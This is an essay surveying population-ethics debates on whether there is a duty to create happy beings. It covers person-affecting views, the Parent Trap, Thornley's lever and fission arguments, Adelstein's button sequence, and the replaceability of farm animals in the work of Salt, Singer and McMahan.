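Campbell and Kaczmarek call this the Parent Trap. It arises whenever having a child would benefit the parent, but giving that child a better life would reduce the parent's well-being by more than this benefit and by less than the child would gain. In a more realistic example, a couple in a poor country would be happier with a child than without one, but the child would do much better with distant relatives in a rich country. If the child's gain is larger than the couple's loss, and these are the only options, they must have the child and send it away.

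This is odd because an option Wilma ought not to take creates the duty. If she could choose only between having no child and having the happy child, all these theories would allow her to have no child.

### Does a parent's prerogative help?

Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that Wilma's permission to have no child does not depend on her being allowed to give extra weight to her own interests. Suppose that you decide whether to create Pebbles, your own welfare is not at stake, and Wilma is a stranger whose welfare would be 10, 12 or 2. The theories still imply that you must create the happy child at Wilma's expense, which seems no more plausible than when Wilma was the one choosing.

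A prerogative may not work even when Wilma decides for herself. Giving her welfare extra weight strengthens the objection that she would be better off with the miserable child than with no child. If her welfare counts double, then even with Pebbles included, the miserable child scores 23, no child 20 and the happy child 14. The prerogative would then excuse her from having the happy child by allowing her to have the miserable one, unless some further rule forbade it.

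Wilma needs permission to give up 2 points of her own welfare, which most people would readily grant her. But that permission would not help you when you decide for her, since the 2 points would not be yours to give up.

### Two repairs

Campbell and Kaczmarek also try to repair stable actualism. Their two versions differ from Spencer's only when no option passes both tests:

- **No Dilemmas Actualism:** every option is then permissible.
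- **No Regrets Actualism:** an option is then permissible if and only if some alternative defeats it and another option defeats that alternative. One option defeats another if it is best for those who would exist if the agent chose the other, and the other is not.

On both versions, Wilma may have no child. On the second, having the miserable child defeats having no child, but having the happy child defeats having the miserable child. Wilma can't complain about missing out on having the miserable child, because she ought not to do that anyway.

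Now suppose that Wilma has only two options. She can have no child, which leaves her at 10, or have a child at −1,000, which raises her to 11. If she has the child, neither option passes both tests. Having the child is terrible for the child, and having no child would not have been best for Wilma, the only person who would then have existed. No Dilemmas Actualism therefore permits her to create a life of torment for a gain of one point. No Regrets Actualism also permits this, because each option defeats the other.

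Spencer's hierarchical actualism gets this case right, since the regrets are 1 and 999. It therefore forbids creating the tormented child, but it still faces the Parent Trap. The repairs avoid that problem but permit creating the child. Campbell and Kaczmarek allow that some other version might avoid both problems, but they think defenders must find it.

### Which complaints are reasonable?

Another approach is to judge a complaint by whether it is reasonable, rather than by whether the person making it actually exists. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell and Kaczmarek, 2026) discusses a theory of this kind from the philosopher Michael McDermott. On this theory, someone who would exist if the agent chose an option can reasonably object to it only if an alternative would be better for that person and would result in less total harm. Harm here includes being worse off than one could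 have been, and having a miserable life when one could have never existed.

If Wilma has no child, she is 2 points worse off than she could have been. But the only way to avoid this harm is to have the miserable child, who would be 11 points worse off than she could have been. Wilma's objection is therefore unreasonable, and she may have no child. (Applied strictly, the theory also lets her object to having the happy child, though she could presumably waive an objection to her own choice.)

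The theory goes wrong elsewhere. In the following case, Ella exists whatever the agent does:

| Option | Ella | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | Never exist |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | −10 | 1,000 |

Even if there is only one other person, McDermott's theory permits A, which leaves Ella miserable and alone. On this theory, Ella can't reasonably object to A because B, which would be better for her, would leave the other person 999 points worse off than C would. Joe Horton's more complicated theory of reasonable objections also permits A.

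Campbell and Kaczmarek prove that the problem is general. Suppose, as these theories imply, that an act is permissible if it results in no harm of either kind. That conflicts with four other claims:

- It is wrong to make everyone miserable when one could instead give the same people, and some extra people, equally good lives.
- If an option harms at most one person, avoiding that harm can't create a duty to do something even worse for that same person.
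- A permissible option can't harm vastly more people than every alternative, and harm each of them vastly more.
- At least one option is always permissible.

The claims conflict if there are a great many others and their welfare under C is high enough. If A and C were the only options, A would harm nobody, so C would not be a duty. By the second claim, adding B as an option can't make C a duty. So A or B must be permissible. But the first claim rules out A, and the third rules out B because B leaves each of the others far worse off than they could have been.

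Of the four claims, Campbell and Kaczmarek think the third would be the easiest to give up. One could say that harm to Ella, who exists anyway, always matters more than a shortfall in a good life that depends on the agent's choice. They test this with a case in which Josie can live alone at 100, live at 101 with many others at 1, or live at 99 with the same others at 99. If Josie always comes first, the agent must choose the second option. Compared with the third, that makes her 2 points better off and each of the others 98 points worse off, and she gains only 1 point over living alone. Most defenders of the asymmetry would reject that choice. Campbell and Kaczmarek conclude that the asymmetry itself is in trouble, because it seems to imply that nobody has a duty to make Ella worse off just to create happy people, and this implication is enough to produce the conflict.

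### Replacing complaints with what is bad

Non-identity cases are also a problem for complaint theories. In Aaron's example, we can create either a person who would live thirty happy years or a different person who would live seventy. If we create the first person, they would have nothing to complain about. According to Aaron, McDermott and Horton both accept that their theories can't explain why it is better to create the second.

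Aaron's own theory therefore replaces complaints with what is bad for individuals, including unfulfilled potential. Aaron argues that the potential that matters is that of the individual's kind, not the individual's own, and imagines a boy with a congenital disease who can't live past fifteen or be better off than a contented dog. The boy fulfils his own potential as fully as the dog does, yet most people think only the boy's life is a tragedy.

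If there is no limit to how good a human life can be, every life might seem to fall infinitely short. Aaron responds by giving less weight to levels of welfare that members of the kind were unlikely to reach. Missing out on a million happy years then matters very little, but dying at fifteen still matters a great deal.

This still leaves a reason against creating any child whose life will contain something bad. Aaron replies that the good in a life can justify the bad without being a reason to create the life, just as a lamppost can stop a dog from running away without pulling in the opposite direction. McMahan had objected that saying this only about procreation is ad hoc. Aaron avoids the objection by claiming that goods *never* give moral reasons, even when they would go to existing people.

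Aaron also applies the objection to people who think there is a very weak reason to create happy lives. If happiness is equally weak at justifying suffering, there will be a reason not to create many very good lives. If it is stronger at justifying suffering than at giving us reasons to create lives, their view has the same gap.

On Aaron's account, Eve's life can be very good for her, and we don't need to compare it with never existing to say so. But the goodness of her life can only make creating her permissible, not required.

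Pummer has a counterexample to views of this kind. Suppose that opening your fridge for a slice of watermelon would cause a woman to appear, fully grown, in a remote place. She would have one happy day and then die peacefully. Her life would fall so far short of a normal human life that, on these views, the reason against creating her should outweigh her single day of happiness. Yet opening the fridge seems permissible. Aaron could say that shortfalls count for very little, but then they would also give only a weak reason to prefer the person who lives to seventy.

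### Complaints about part of a life

Pummer still appeals to complaints but allows people to complain about part of a life that is good overall. Amy would suffer for six months and be happy for sixty years. Because she could complain about the suffering, it gives a requiring reason not to create her, although she would have no complaint about her life as a whole. Her happiness gives a permitting reason strong enough to defeat that requiring reason when the only alternative is to create nobody.

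Suppose the agent could instead create Bobby, with sixty years of happiness and no suffering. In Pummer's view, happiness gives a permitting reason to choose one option over another only if the first contains more happiness. Amy would be no happier than Bobby, so nothing justifies her suffering when the agent could create Bobby, and creating her is wrong. Creating nobody is still permissible. This view solves one version of the non-identity problem without requiring that Amy be worse off than she would otherwise have been.

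If Amy would have forty happy years and Bobby sixty, and neither would suffer at all, Pummer thinks the agent may create either. He suspects that people who disagree haven't really imagined a life without even mild boredom. That may be true of some of them, but others will think the twenty extra happy years are enough to require the agent to choose Bobby.

If Amy and Bobby would each also suffer for six months, Pummer wants to say that it is wrong to create Amy rather than Bobby. So he adds that a person's happiness can *silence* some of the reason against creating that person. Bobby's extra happiness silences part of the reason against creating him, which leaves a stronger reason against creating Amy. Pummer supports this with a case in which pressing a red button would prevent Fred from breaking his toe but would also create Amy. It seems wrong not to press the button. But six months of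 suffering is presumably worse than a broken toe, so there would be no duty to help Fred unless Amy's happiness silenced the reason against creating her.

Silencing leads to a problem like the Parent Trap. Suppose there is also a green button, which would create Bobby, with sixty happy years and no suffering, but do nothing for Fred. Pressing neither button is wrong because the red one would save Fred's toe, and pressing the red one is wrong because the agent could create Bobby instead of Amy. The agent must therefore press the green button and create Bobby, even though this helps nobody who would exist anyway. Pummer finds this plausible, but mentions a revised principle on which pressing neither button would be permissible. Anyone who thinks Wilma is permitted to have no child has good reason to prefer the revision.

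Pummer agrees that Eve's life would be good from her own point of view. Her gratitude would count in favour of creating her, but ignoring this would not be wrong, unkind or irrational, because no one would have a complaint. This is hard to reconcile with Pummer's argument about Lucy, which implied that never existing can be worse for someone who never exists. Eve might then have a complaint even if she never exists. Pummer could reply, as Roberts does, that such a loss does not matter morally, or that a complaint requires an actual point of view. With either reply, Pummer would still have to explain why Eve has no complaint about something that is worse for her.

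## Which arguments say that there is sometimes a duty to create happy beings?

Nearly all the theories in the last two sections allow an agent to ignore Eve's button, and their critics have mostly attacked them one at a time. A critic could challenge them all by appealing to intuition. Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, quotes an older case of Pummer's, in which pushing a button would create billions of happy people on several Eden-like planets, at no cost to anyone. Pummer, who now defends the asymmetry, thought at the time that it would be wrong not to push it. But someone who sees nothing wrong with ignoring Eve's button may not be persuaded by a case with billions of people. Adelstein and Thornley have therefore looked for premises that even defenders of the asymmetry might accept.

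### Amy, Bobby or both

In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, Thornley (writing as EJT, 2024) argues against any person-affecting view on which, if nobody else gains or loses, an agent may create a being with a good life but has no duty to. Thornley divides these views by what they imply about a non-identity case, in which an agent has to choose between creating Amy, whose life would be barely good (welfare 1), and creating Bobby, whose life would be wonderful (welfare 100). On a *narrow* view, such as Spencer's, the agent may create either, while on a *wide* view, such as Frick's, the agent must create Bobby.

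In a case that Thornley calls Expanded Non-Identity, the agent can also create both:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Only Amy | 1 | Never exists |
| Only Bobby | Never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Defenders of a narrow view must accept at least one of three verdicts, all of them hard to believe:

- **Creating only Amy is permissible.** But creating both would be better for Amy, would give Bobby a good life and would make the two perfectly equal. So an agent may choose an option that another option dominates.
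- **Creating both is permissible.** But this is far worse for Bobby than creating only Bobby, and all it adds is a mediocre life for Amy. Bobby's 100 could be any number, however high.
- **Only creating Bobby alone is permissible.** But creating Amy alone was permissible when the agent couldn't create both. So adding an option has made another option wrong, although the added option is itself wrong to choose. Thornley calls this Losers Can Dislodge Winners.

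The last verdict resembles the choice in a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. He ordered apple pie when the options were apple and blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waiter told him there was also cherry.

In the comments on Thornley's post, Michael St. Jules replies that the story is odd only because nobody can see why cherry pie would matter, whereas a narrow view comes with an explanation. On a complaint theory, for example, Amy can complain about a life at 1 only if she could have had a life at 10. This explains the change, but Amy would be complaining about missing an outcome that the agent ought not to choose anyway, which is also what was odd about Wilma's case. Campbell and Kaczmarek's No Regrets Actualism disregards such complaints and permits the agent to create just Amy, the dominated option.

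### Two levers

Wide views avoid this trilemma because they don't permit creating Amy alone when the agent could create Bobby instead. They face a problem in a case called Two-Shot Non-Identity, in which the agent first chooses whether to create Amy at 1, and later chooses whether to create Bobby at 100. A person-affecting view implies that each choice, taken separately, is optional. But creating Amy and then not creating Bobby has the same result as choosing Amy over Bobby in a single choice, which is wrong on a wide view.

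Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby, who will otherwise come to exist. If someone ties the levers together, the agent can only pull both or neither, so must choose between Amy and Bobby.

A defender could hold that pulling both levers is wrong when they are tied together but permissible when they are separate, though it is hard to see why a rope should matter so much. Alternatively, a defender could hold that pulling both is always wrong, but then what people may do depends on what they did years ago. For example, someone who once had a child with a fairly good life must have another if the new child's life would be better, and someone who once declined to have an extremely happy child must not now have a child whose life would be merely wonderful. A compromise is to say that creating Amy and not Bobby is wrong only if the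 agent foresaw both choices, or intended all along not to create Bobby. But the first condition still leads to the same odd verdicts when people foresee their choices, and Thornley doubts that intentions affect what is permissible, as opposed to who deserves blame.

If neither ropes nor past choices matter, there is a duty to create Bobby:

1. On a wide view, it is wrong to pull both levers when they are tied together.
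2. Tying them makes no moral difference, so it is also wrong to pull both when they are separate.
3. So if the agent has pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one.
4. Past choices make no moral difference, so it is wrong to pull the right lever even if the agent never touched the left one.
5. To pull the right lever is to decline to create Bobby, so there is a duty to create Bobby.

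This is a duty and not just a reason, although it applies only when all else is equal. The argument assumes that Bobby's life would be good, but not that existing is better for him than never existing. The dilemma refutes only the claim that creating happy beings is always optional, so someone could accept everything above and hold that creating them is always wrong, though few would want to take that view.

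### Can a plan be wrong if its last step isn't?

Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that tying the levers matters because it removes two options, creating both people and creating neither. Thornley replies with a case that has four buttons, one each for creating only Amy, only Bobby, both or neither. All four options are available, but people who hold wide views will still think it wrong to press the button for Amy alone.

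St. Jules proposes evaluating whole plans. At the start, any plan that ends with only Amy is wrong, with or without the rope, because the agent could bring about a world with only Bobby instead. Once Amy exists, that world is no longer possible, so the agent may create Bobby or not. Any mistake came earlier, when the agent created Amy without committing to create Bobby too. On this proposal, line 3 does not follow from line 2, because a plan can be wrong even if its last step is not.

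Thornley asks why an agent should make that commitment. It isn't better for Amy. If it is better for Bobby, that seems to be because existing is better for him, which would suggest a duty to create him in any case. St. Jules replies that someone who takes a wide view can rank Bobby's life above Amy's without claiming that anything is better for Bobby in particular. Another difficulty arises if an agent creates Amy, sincerely meaning to create Bobby as well, and then changes their mind. The agent apparently does nothing wrong at any point, although it would have been wrong to bring about the same result by pulling two levers tied together.

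A defender would still do best to reject the step from line 2 to line 3. That means accepting that two innocent choices can add up to a result that it would be wrong to choose outright, but this is easier to accept than any of the three verdicts about narrow views. Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, suggests why the number of choices might matter. Gloor thinks that creating Amy instead of Bobby is wrong because it is careless about possible people. If Amy and Bobby didn't know which of them would exist, or at what level, neither would ask for a world with only one person at 1. But suppose a twenty-year-old wants a child and knows that embryo selection will make much happier children possible in fifteen years. Having the child now might be a little selfish, but it isn't careless, because waiting fifteen years is a lot to ask.

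### Frank, Bob and the medicine

Adelstein's argument also depends on whether two acts are morally equivalent to one, but it moves from a claim about the two acts to a claim about the one. An agent can press a creation button. This creates Frank, who will live to seventy, and sends an existing person, Bob, medicine that will give him three more months of life. Once the agent has pressed it, a transfer button becomes available. Pressing that button redirects the medicine to Frank before it reaches Bob, and Frank will then live to ninety.

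| Buttons pressed | Bob | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No extra time | Never exists |
| Creation only | Three more months | Lives to 70 |
| Creation, then transfer | No extra time | Lives to 90 |

Adelstein argues that one should press the creation button, which benefits Bob and gives Frank a good life, and then the transfer button, because Frank would gain much more than Bob would lose. Together, the two buttons create Frank, who lives to ninety, and change nothing else. According to a principle called Sequential Desirability, if one should press a sequence of buttons, one should also press any single button that has the same effects. One should therefore press a button that only creates Frank.

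Sequential Desirability is hard to deny. The single button might work by lowering a paperclip that presses the other two, and this mechanism could hardly make it not worth pressing. Rejecting the principle wouldn't help much either, because there would still be a reason to perform a series of acts whose only result is a happy person.

Adelstein uses "should" to mean that there is most reason to do something, and claims to show only that there is some reason to create happy people, not an obligation. A duty would follow if pressing each button were a duty and the joining principle held for duties too. Like Thornley, Adelstein doesn't need to assume that existing is better for Frank than never existing. It is enough that the creation button leaves nobody worse off and that ninety good years are better for Frank than seventy.

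Further buttons lead to more demanding conclusions. Suppose a parent could create a child with 50 units of happiness and 49.9 of suffering, and then spare the child 40 of those units of suffering by enduring 39 themselves. If both acts are worth doing, the parent has most reason to endure 39 units of suffering to create a child with 50 units of happiness and 9.9 of suffering. Adelstein notes that this may be more than duty requires.

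### Is the transfer still required once Frank's existence is settled?

When the agent decides about the transfer, Frank is going to exist either way. It seems obvious that the agent should give one person twenty years rather than give another three months. Most defenders of the asymmetry have to agree. On Frick's theory, for example, creating a person gives the agent a reason to make that person's life go well. An agent who refused the transfer because the creation button created Frank would be treating him worse than an otherwise identical person whom somebody else had created. Someone who thinks people don't count until they are born could refuse, but only if Frank is not yet born.

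The creation button is the weaker point. An agent who expects to transfer the medicine knows that Bob will get nothing, so the only result of pressing the creation button will be that Frank exists. If there is no reason to create Frank, there is then no reason to press it. This is backward induction: working out what one will do later and choosing now in the light of it. Adelstein considers it perhaps the most promising reply, but raises several objections:

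- It seems irrational to turn down an act just because it would lead to another act worth doing.
- The agent must hope, before pressing the creation button, to do the wrong thing afterwards and leave the medicine with Bob.
- The agent must prefer a button that gives Bob 8 units of welfare, with no transfer to follow, over one that gives him 10 but makes the transfer possible.

The preference in the last objection is sensible if Bob would otherwise end up with nothing. The hope is more awkward, but we should expect it if Frank's interests give the agent reasons only once his existence is settled. Someone already committed to the asymmetry can therefore accept both and use backward induction to block the argument.

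Others may say that creating Frank is neutral, and that this neutrality is "greedy", meaning that it can cancel out Bob's gain. Adelstein replies that if the creation button gave Bob seventy more happy years, and the transfer would give Frank three hundred, only an extremely greedy neutrality could make the creation button not worth pressing. A defender of greedy neutrality might respond that there is a limit on how well off anyone can be. Suppose that nobody can have more than 100,000 units of welfare, that creating someone at 10,000 is worthwhile only if existing people gain 50,000, and that a transfer must quadruple the benefit. Transferring Bob's gain would then have to give Frank 200,000 units, which is impossible. Adelstein thinks this defence needs too many controversial assumptions, and it is certainly fragile.

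### The same argument about outcomes

Backward induction doesn't help if the argument compares outcomes instead of acts. Adelstein therefore gives a second version, on which the world is better with Frank and Bob's three months than with neither, and better still after the transfer. If "better than" is transitive, the world is better with Frank in it. Thornley reports a similar argument from Tomi Francis, with larger numbers:

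| Outcome | A hundred existing people | Ten billion extra people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Never exist |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B seems better than A, because the hundred gain and the ten billion added people have good lives. C seems better than B, because the hundred lose only one point each while the ten billion gain 59 each. So C is better than A, although the only difference between them is the ten billion happy lives. Like Broome's argument against neutrality, this argument shows at most that the outcome is better, not that there is a reason or duty to bring it about. It doesn't assume that existing is better for the ten billion. However, a defender of greedy neutrality will deny that B is better than A.

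A commenter called titotal accepts that B is better than A but holds that C is worse than B before anyone chooses, because the ten billion are only hypothetical, and becomes better once they exist. Thornley objects that an agent might then choose B and later pay to switch to C, which was available for free at the start. St. Jules prefers a method based on work by the economist Partha Dasgupta. It first discards any outcome that is worse than another outcome with the same people, which eliminates B. It then compares the remaining outcomes by how good they are for the people who exist anyway, and A and C come out equal. Thornley finds this unconvincing as an argument that B is not better than A, but more plausible as an argument that choosing A is permissible. The dilemma about Amy and Bobby is meant for people who give up the first claim and defend only the second.

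Francis also argues that it is better to create a happier person than a less happy one. In the example, Adam exists whatever the agent chooses. An outcome with Adam at welfare level 99 and Eve at 100 is as good as one with Adam at 100 and Eve at 99, since they have only swapped places. The second outcome is better than one with Adam at 99 and a different person, Steve, at 1. So, with Adam at 99 either way, it is better to create Eve at 100 than Steve at 1. Defenders of a narrow view can keep it by saying that the agent may create Steve even though creating Eve is better.

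### If one person became two

Person-affecting views assume that there is a clear difference between helping someone who exists and creating someone new. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, questions this with a case adapted from Parfit. Surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact copy of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would each have all of Anna's psychological features, and her stream of consciousness would continue into both. The table gives Anna's welfare before any split, and what Lefty and Righty would have afterwards:

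| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

If Lefty and Righty are both new beings, their happiness gives no reason to choose Split A, and Anna loses 10 points. But Split A seems better for Anna. If only Lefty survived the operation, Anna would have a wonderful future, and it is hard to see how Righty also surviving could make her worse off. As Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" Counting only one of them as new would be arbitrary, since the two halves of the brain could be exactly alike.

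One might count Lefty and Righty at half weight each. Split C would then be worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, less than the 80 of no split. Thornley argues that Split C is nevertheless better for Anna. Split B is better for her than no split, because Lefty's life alone would bring the total to 100 and Righty's existence takes nothing away from that. Split C is better for her than Split B, because it has more total welfare and more equality. Half weights also have the strange implication that Anna would do better with Lefty at −180 and Righty at −10 than with Lefty alone at −100.

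The remaining answer is that Lefty and Righty both count fully, as continuations of Anna. But person-affecting views then face problems much like those they were meant to avoid. If one adds up welfare and must do what is best, there can be a duty to create a happy extra Lefty instead of relieving someone else's suffering. There can also be a duty to split everyone in a wonderful world into so many people that each has a life barely worth living. Thornley calls this Repugnant Fission.

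None of this shows that there is a duty to press Eve's button. Where the argument yields a duty to create Lefty and Righty, the reason is that their lives are good for Anna, who exists anyway. The argument doesn't assume that existing is better for a wholly new being. Thornley concludes that person-affecting views lose their main advantages over views like the total view and keep their own problems.

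On the forum page for Thornley's paper, a commenter suggests counting only the better-off of Lefty and Righty, as long as neither is miserable. Split B is then worth 100, no split 80 and Split C 70, so the agent should choose Split B. The commenter also suggests giving each further copy a smaller weight. If each counted half as much as the one before, all the copies together could never count for more than twice the best-off one, which would avoid Repugnant Fission. Righty might well object that both rules make 50 points of Righty's welfare matter less than 30 of Lefty's.

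The commenter also gives a better reply, which is that Repugnant Fission is worse for nobody and resembles a choice between a wonderful life of ordinary length and an immensely long life that is barely good at each moment. The puzzle is then about how to add up welfare within a life, rather than about creating people. Thornley answers that each person with a mediocre life after the split is continuous with somebody who could have had a wonderful one. But person-affecting views appeal to people largely because they never require existing people to lose out for the sake of people who would otherwise not exist, and in Repugnant Fission the original people don't lose out.

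### What is at stake for human extinction

How much it matters to prevent human extinction depends heavily on whether person-affecting views are true. In Thornley's example, giving $4,500 to a malaria charity saves a child, who lives for seventy more good years. Giving it to a charity that works against nuclear war raises the probability that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives of seventy years, the expected gain is ten lives, or 700 years. On a person-affecting view, those lives don't matter in the same way as the child's. On some such views, if welfare were all that mattered, it would be wrong to endure a scratched finger so that future generations could exist. Thornley's *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* argues that people who become more confident in the total view should put more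 effort into humanity's long-term survival. But the total view, combined with maximising expected value, can require everyone alive to give up a wonderful life for a barely good one to make such a future more likely by one in a million. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025) concludes that democratic governments cannot use the argument from future lives to guide their policy on catastrophes, because its implications are so extreme.

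## What follows for animals that do not yet exist?

Farmers decide how many animals will exist, and people who drain marshes or stop eating pork affect the number less directly. The arguments about Eve apply to these decisions if animals have welfare. Pummer defines well-being in terms of people just for convenience, and thinks chickens can clearly have it too.

### Moral status and a claim to be created

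Suppose chicks will hatch on a farm next spring whatever the farmer does, and the farmer is choosing their cages now. Small cages will hurt the chicks once they exist, which is a reason to order bigger ones. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, holds that animals can have rights because they have interests, and that the interests of future beings can be the basis for claims on people even before those beings exist.

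Now suppose the farmer is deciding whether to hatch any chicks. If they hatch, they will have moral status, so their suffering will matter for their own sake. But moral status only determines how a being's interests count, and doesn't give a possible chick an interest in hatching. Feinberg thinks future generations have rights only if they come into existence, and a chick that never hatches doesn't meet that condition. McMahan (2008), in *Eating Animals the Nice Way*, likewise denies that any individual has an interest in coming to exist, because interests arise only once somebody exists to have them.

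People who fully agree about the moral status of chickens can therefore still disagree about whether there is any reason to create one, just as people who agree that Eve would matter disagree about her button.

### Does the pig benefit from the demand for bacon?

In 1896, the British essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since without that demand there would be no pigs. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) explains the argument that meat eaters are responsible for one animal's death but also for the next animal's existence, and that the benefit to the second makes up for the loss to the first. The food writers Michael Pollan and Hugh Fearnley-Whittingstall have revived the argument in this century.

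Henry Salt, an English animal rights campaigner, attacked this reasoning for almost thirty years and called it the "logic of the larder" in an essay of that name in *The Humanities of Diet* (1914). His main objection is that nobody can compare existence with non-existence. In *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923), he writes that a life can be happy or unhappy, but "of non-existence we can predicate nothing". He recalls an 1883 parliamentary debate in which a defender of pigeon-shooting argued that a pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. Another member replied that Parliament had to consider the pigeon once it existed, not before.

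Salt also objects that if animals owed us something for their lives, the debt would excuse almost any treatment. Fox-hunters used this defence, as did experimenters who bred their own guinea pigs. In *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896), he imagines a pig protesting that it never agreed to be butchered in return for its life.

Salt's objection about comparison is an early form of noncomparativism. If Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, it fails, because existing can be better for a contented pig that does exist. But even they would deny that if people gave up pork and no more pigs were born, this would be worse for the pigs that never existed. And even if Salt is right that the comparison makes no sense, it doesn't follow that being born can't be shown to be an advantage to the pig, because its life could be good for it noncomparatively, as McMahan holds.

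Salt's objection about debts is stronger because it holds whether or not life is a benefit. Parents also give their children life, but this doesn't entitle parents to kill them.

Stephen's remark has another problem. A living pig has at most benefited from past demand for bacon, and today's demand is why someone will kill it. A pig that nobody has bred yet has no interests. Nor does the species, if Feinberg is right that individual elephants can have interests but elephants as a species cannot. On his view, people may have duties to protect a threatened species, but they owe them to future human beings.

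### One hen or four

Stephen's argument can be made without claiming that the pig benefits. In Singer's version, which he calls the replaceability argument, painlessly killing an animal is acceptable if it is replaced by another whose life will be at least as pleasant as the rest of the first animal's life would have been. Salt's objection about comparison doesn't apply to this version, because it is a claim about how much good there is.

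Whether a hedonistic utilitarian should accept it depends on whose good counts. On the total view, everyone's good counts, including that of animals who will exist only if we create them. On what Singer calls the *prior existence* view, only the good of those who exist or will exist whatever we decide counts. This includes chicks that will hatch next spring in any case, but not those whose hatching depends on the farmer's decision.

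Suppose a farmer has a hen who would live for eight years with 5 units of welfare a year, or 40 in total. The farmer could instead painlessly kill her at age two and replace her with a similar hen, then do the same twice more. Four hens would then live for two years each, with 10 units each, which is also 40 in total.

| View | One hen for eight years | Four hens for two years each | Killing and replacing |
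|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 40 | 40 | Neither better nor worse |
| Average, for these hens alone | 40 | 10 | Worse |
| Prior existence, when the first hen is two | 40 | 10 | Worse |

The total view ranks the outcomes equally only if nothing else changes. If people would enjoy eating the hens, killing and replacing them is better, and a maximiser has a duty to do it. If slaughter frightens the hens, killing and replacing them is worse.

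The average view ranks the four hens lower because it divides the same total among more beings. If the average includes everyone who ever lives, the difference is much smaller, but it remains as long as the overall total is positive. The killing itself does not affect the ranking, since four hens that died naturally at age two would lower the average just as much.

The prior existence view is the only one of the three on which the first hen's loss of 30 units makes killing her objectionable. On this view, her successors' happiness can't make up for the loss, because they will exist only if the farmer kills her.

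Person-affecting views that rank worlds may not reach the same verdict. Suppose adding happy beings is neutral, and the three later hens would be slightly happier, with 12 units each. Compare three worlds:

- **Alone:** the first hen has 40 units, and the others never exist.
- **Together:** the first hen has 40 units, and the others have 1 each.
- **Replaced:** the first hen has 10 units, and the others have 12 each.

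"Replaced" gives the same four hens more welfare than "Together" and shares it more equally. So, by Broome's argument about greedy neutrality, "Replaced" can't be worse than "Alone". Adding the new hens offsets the loss of the hen that the farmer kills. Anyone who wants to protect the first hen should appeal to reasons instead, as Frick does. The farmer has a reason to benefit a hen who exists, but no reason to create her successors.

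### Singer's limits on replaceability

Singer thinks the argument does little to justify ordinary meat eating. It can't justify factory farming, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them. It also seems to imply that we should replace most human beings with a much larger number of small happy animals, such as mice. If defenders reply that it is better to create happy people, they should give up most meat, since land can usually feed more people on plants. Finally, if animals are replaceable, so are human beings at a similar mental level. To illustrate, Singer imagines parents who have their child cloned to provide a source of organs. The clone never develops beyond the mental level of an infant, lives happily, and dies painlessly when the child needs a transplant.

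Yet Singer accepts that some animals are replaceable. Animals that are conscious but not self-conscious have no desires about their future, so a painless death frustrates none. He says the birth of one such animal makes up for the death of another, but a person who wants to go on living loses something that the birth of someone else can't make up for.

This may not cover many farm animals. One response published with Singer's chapter gives the example of a cow walking towards greener grass. If someone kills her on the way, her desire is frustrated, even if she has no concept of life or death.

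The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a different worry. If preferences are what matter, he asked, why can't creating and satisfying new preferences make up for frustrating a person's desire to live? Singer replied with a *debit* view, on which creating a preference is like entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. This view explains why there is no duty to have a happy child, but it also implies that having one is wrong, because everyone dies with some preferences unsatisfied. Singer therefore adds a second kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences. He finds it obvious that a universe of happy sheep is better than one with no sentient life.

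McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, argues that this combination fails. If the second kind of value can outweigh the debits in a child's life, then enough of it, in the lives of enough new people, can outweigh one person's desire to go on living, which makes persons replaceable. If it can't outweigh any debits, it is wrong to have children. Singer needs this value to outweigh the debits in a child's life but not an existing person's desire to go on living, and it is hard to see how it could do both.

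McMahan also rejects Singer's use of the non-identity problem. Singer argues that if it is wrong to have a less happy child instead of a happier one, the interests of possible beings must count, which brings us closer to replaceability. But in that choice the same number of people exist either way, whereas replacing a hen brings an additional hen into existence. McMahan compares saving a twenty-year-old, who will then live to eighty, with creating someone who will live to sixty. Each act adds sixty years of life, but it is hard to believe that the reasons to save and to create are equally strong.

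### Giving up the total view, or keeping it

In *Killing Happy Animals*, a dissertation that became a book in 2013, Višak (2011) argues that utilitarians don't have to accept replaceability. In the book, Višak objects to the common assumption that utilitarianism as such allows animal-friendly farming, since total utilitarianism could justify it but prior existence utilitarianism could not. Višak prefers to reject replaceability, on the grounds that coming into existence doesn't benefit an animal.

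McMahan points out the familiar problem that prior existence utilitarianism gives no reason, apart from effects on others, against breeding animals whose lives would be wholly bad. Višak later defended a more elaborate person-affecting theory in a 2015 collection, *The Ethics of Killing Animals*. According to its review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, replaceability doesn't follow from this theory, while Shelly Kagan argues in the same volume that utilitarians should accept replaceability, partly because of the total view.

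*Against Animal Replaceability* tries to block the argument by proposing that what follows from a *sequence* of acts is not a consequence of any single act in it. The new hen's happy life results from killing one hen and then breeding another, so on this view it can't justify the killing. But a farmer deciding whether to adopt the whole practice is choosing the sequence, and its consequences include the new hen's life. The restriction also wouldn't apply if a single press of a button made a machine kill one hen and hatch another.

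### Humane farming

In a 2008 article, McMahan considers the most favourable case for eating meat, which he calls *benign carnivorism*. The animals have good lives, die painlessly after a considerable part of their natural lifespan, and would never have existed if people didn't eat them. Real farms rarely come close to meeting these conditions. Chickens can live for about eight years, for example, but farms usually kill them before they are a year old.

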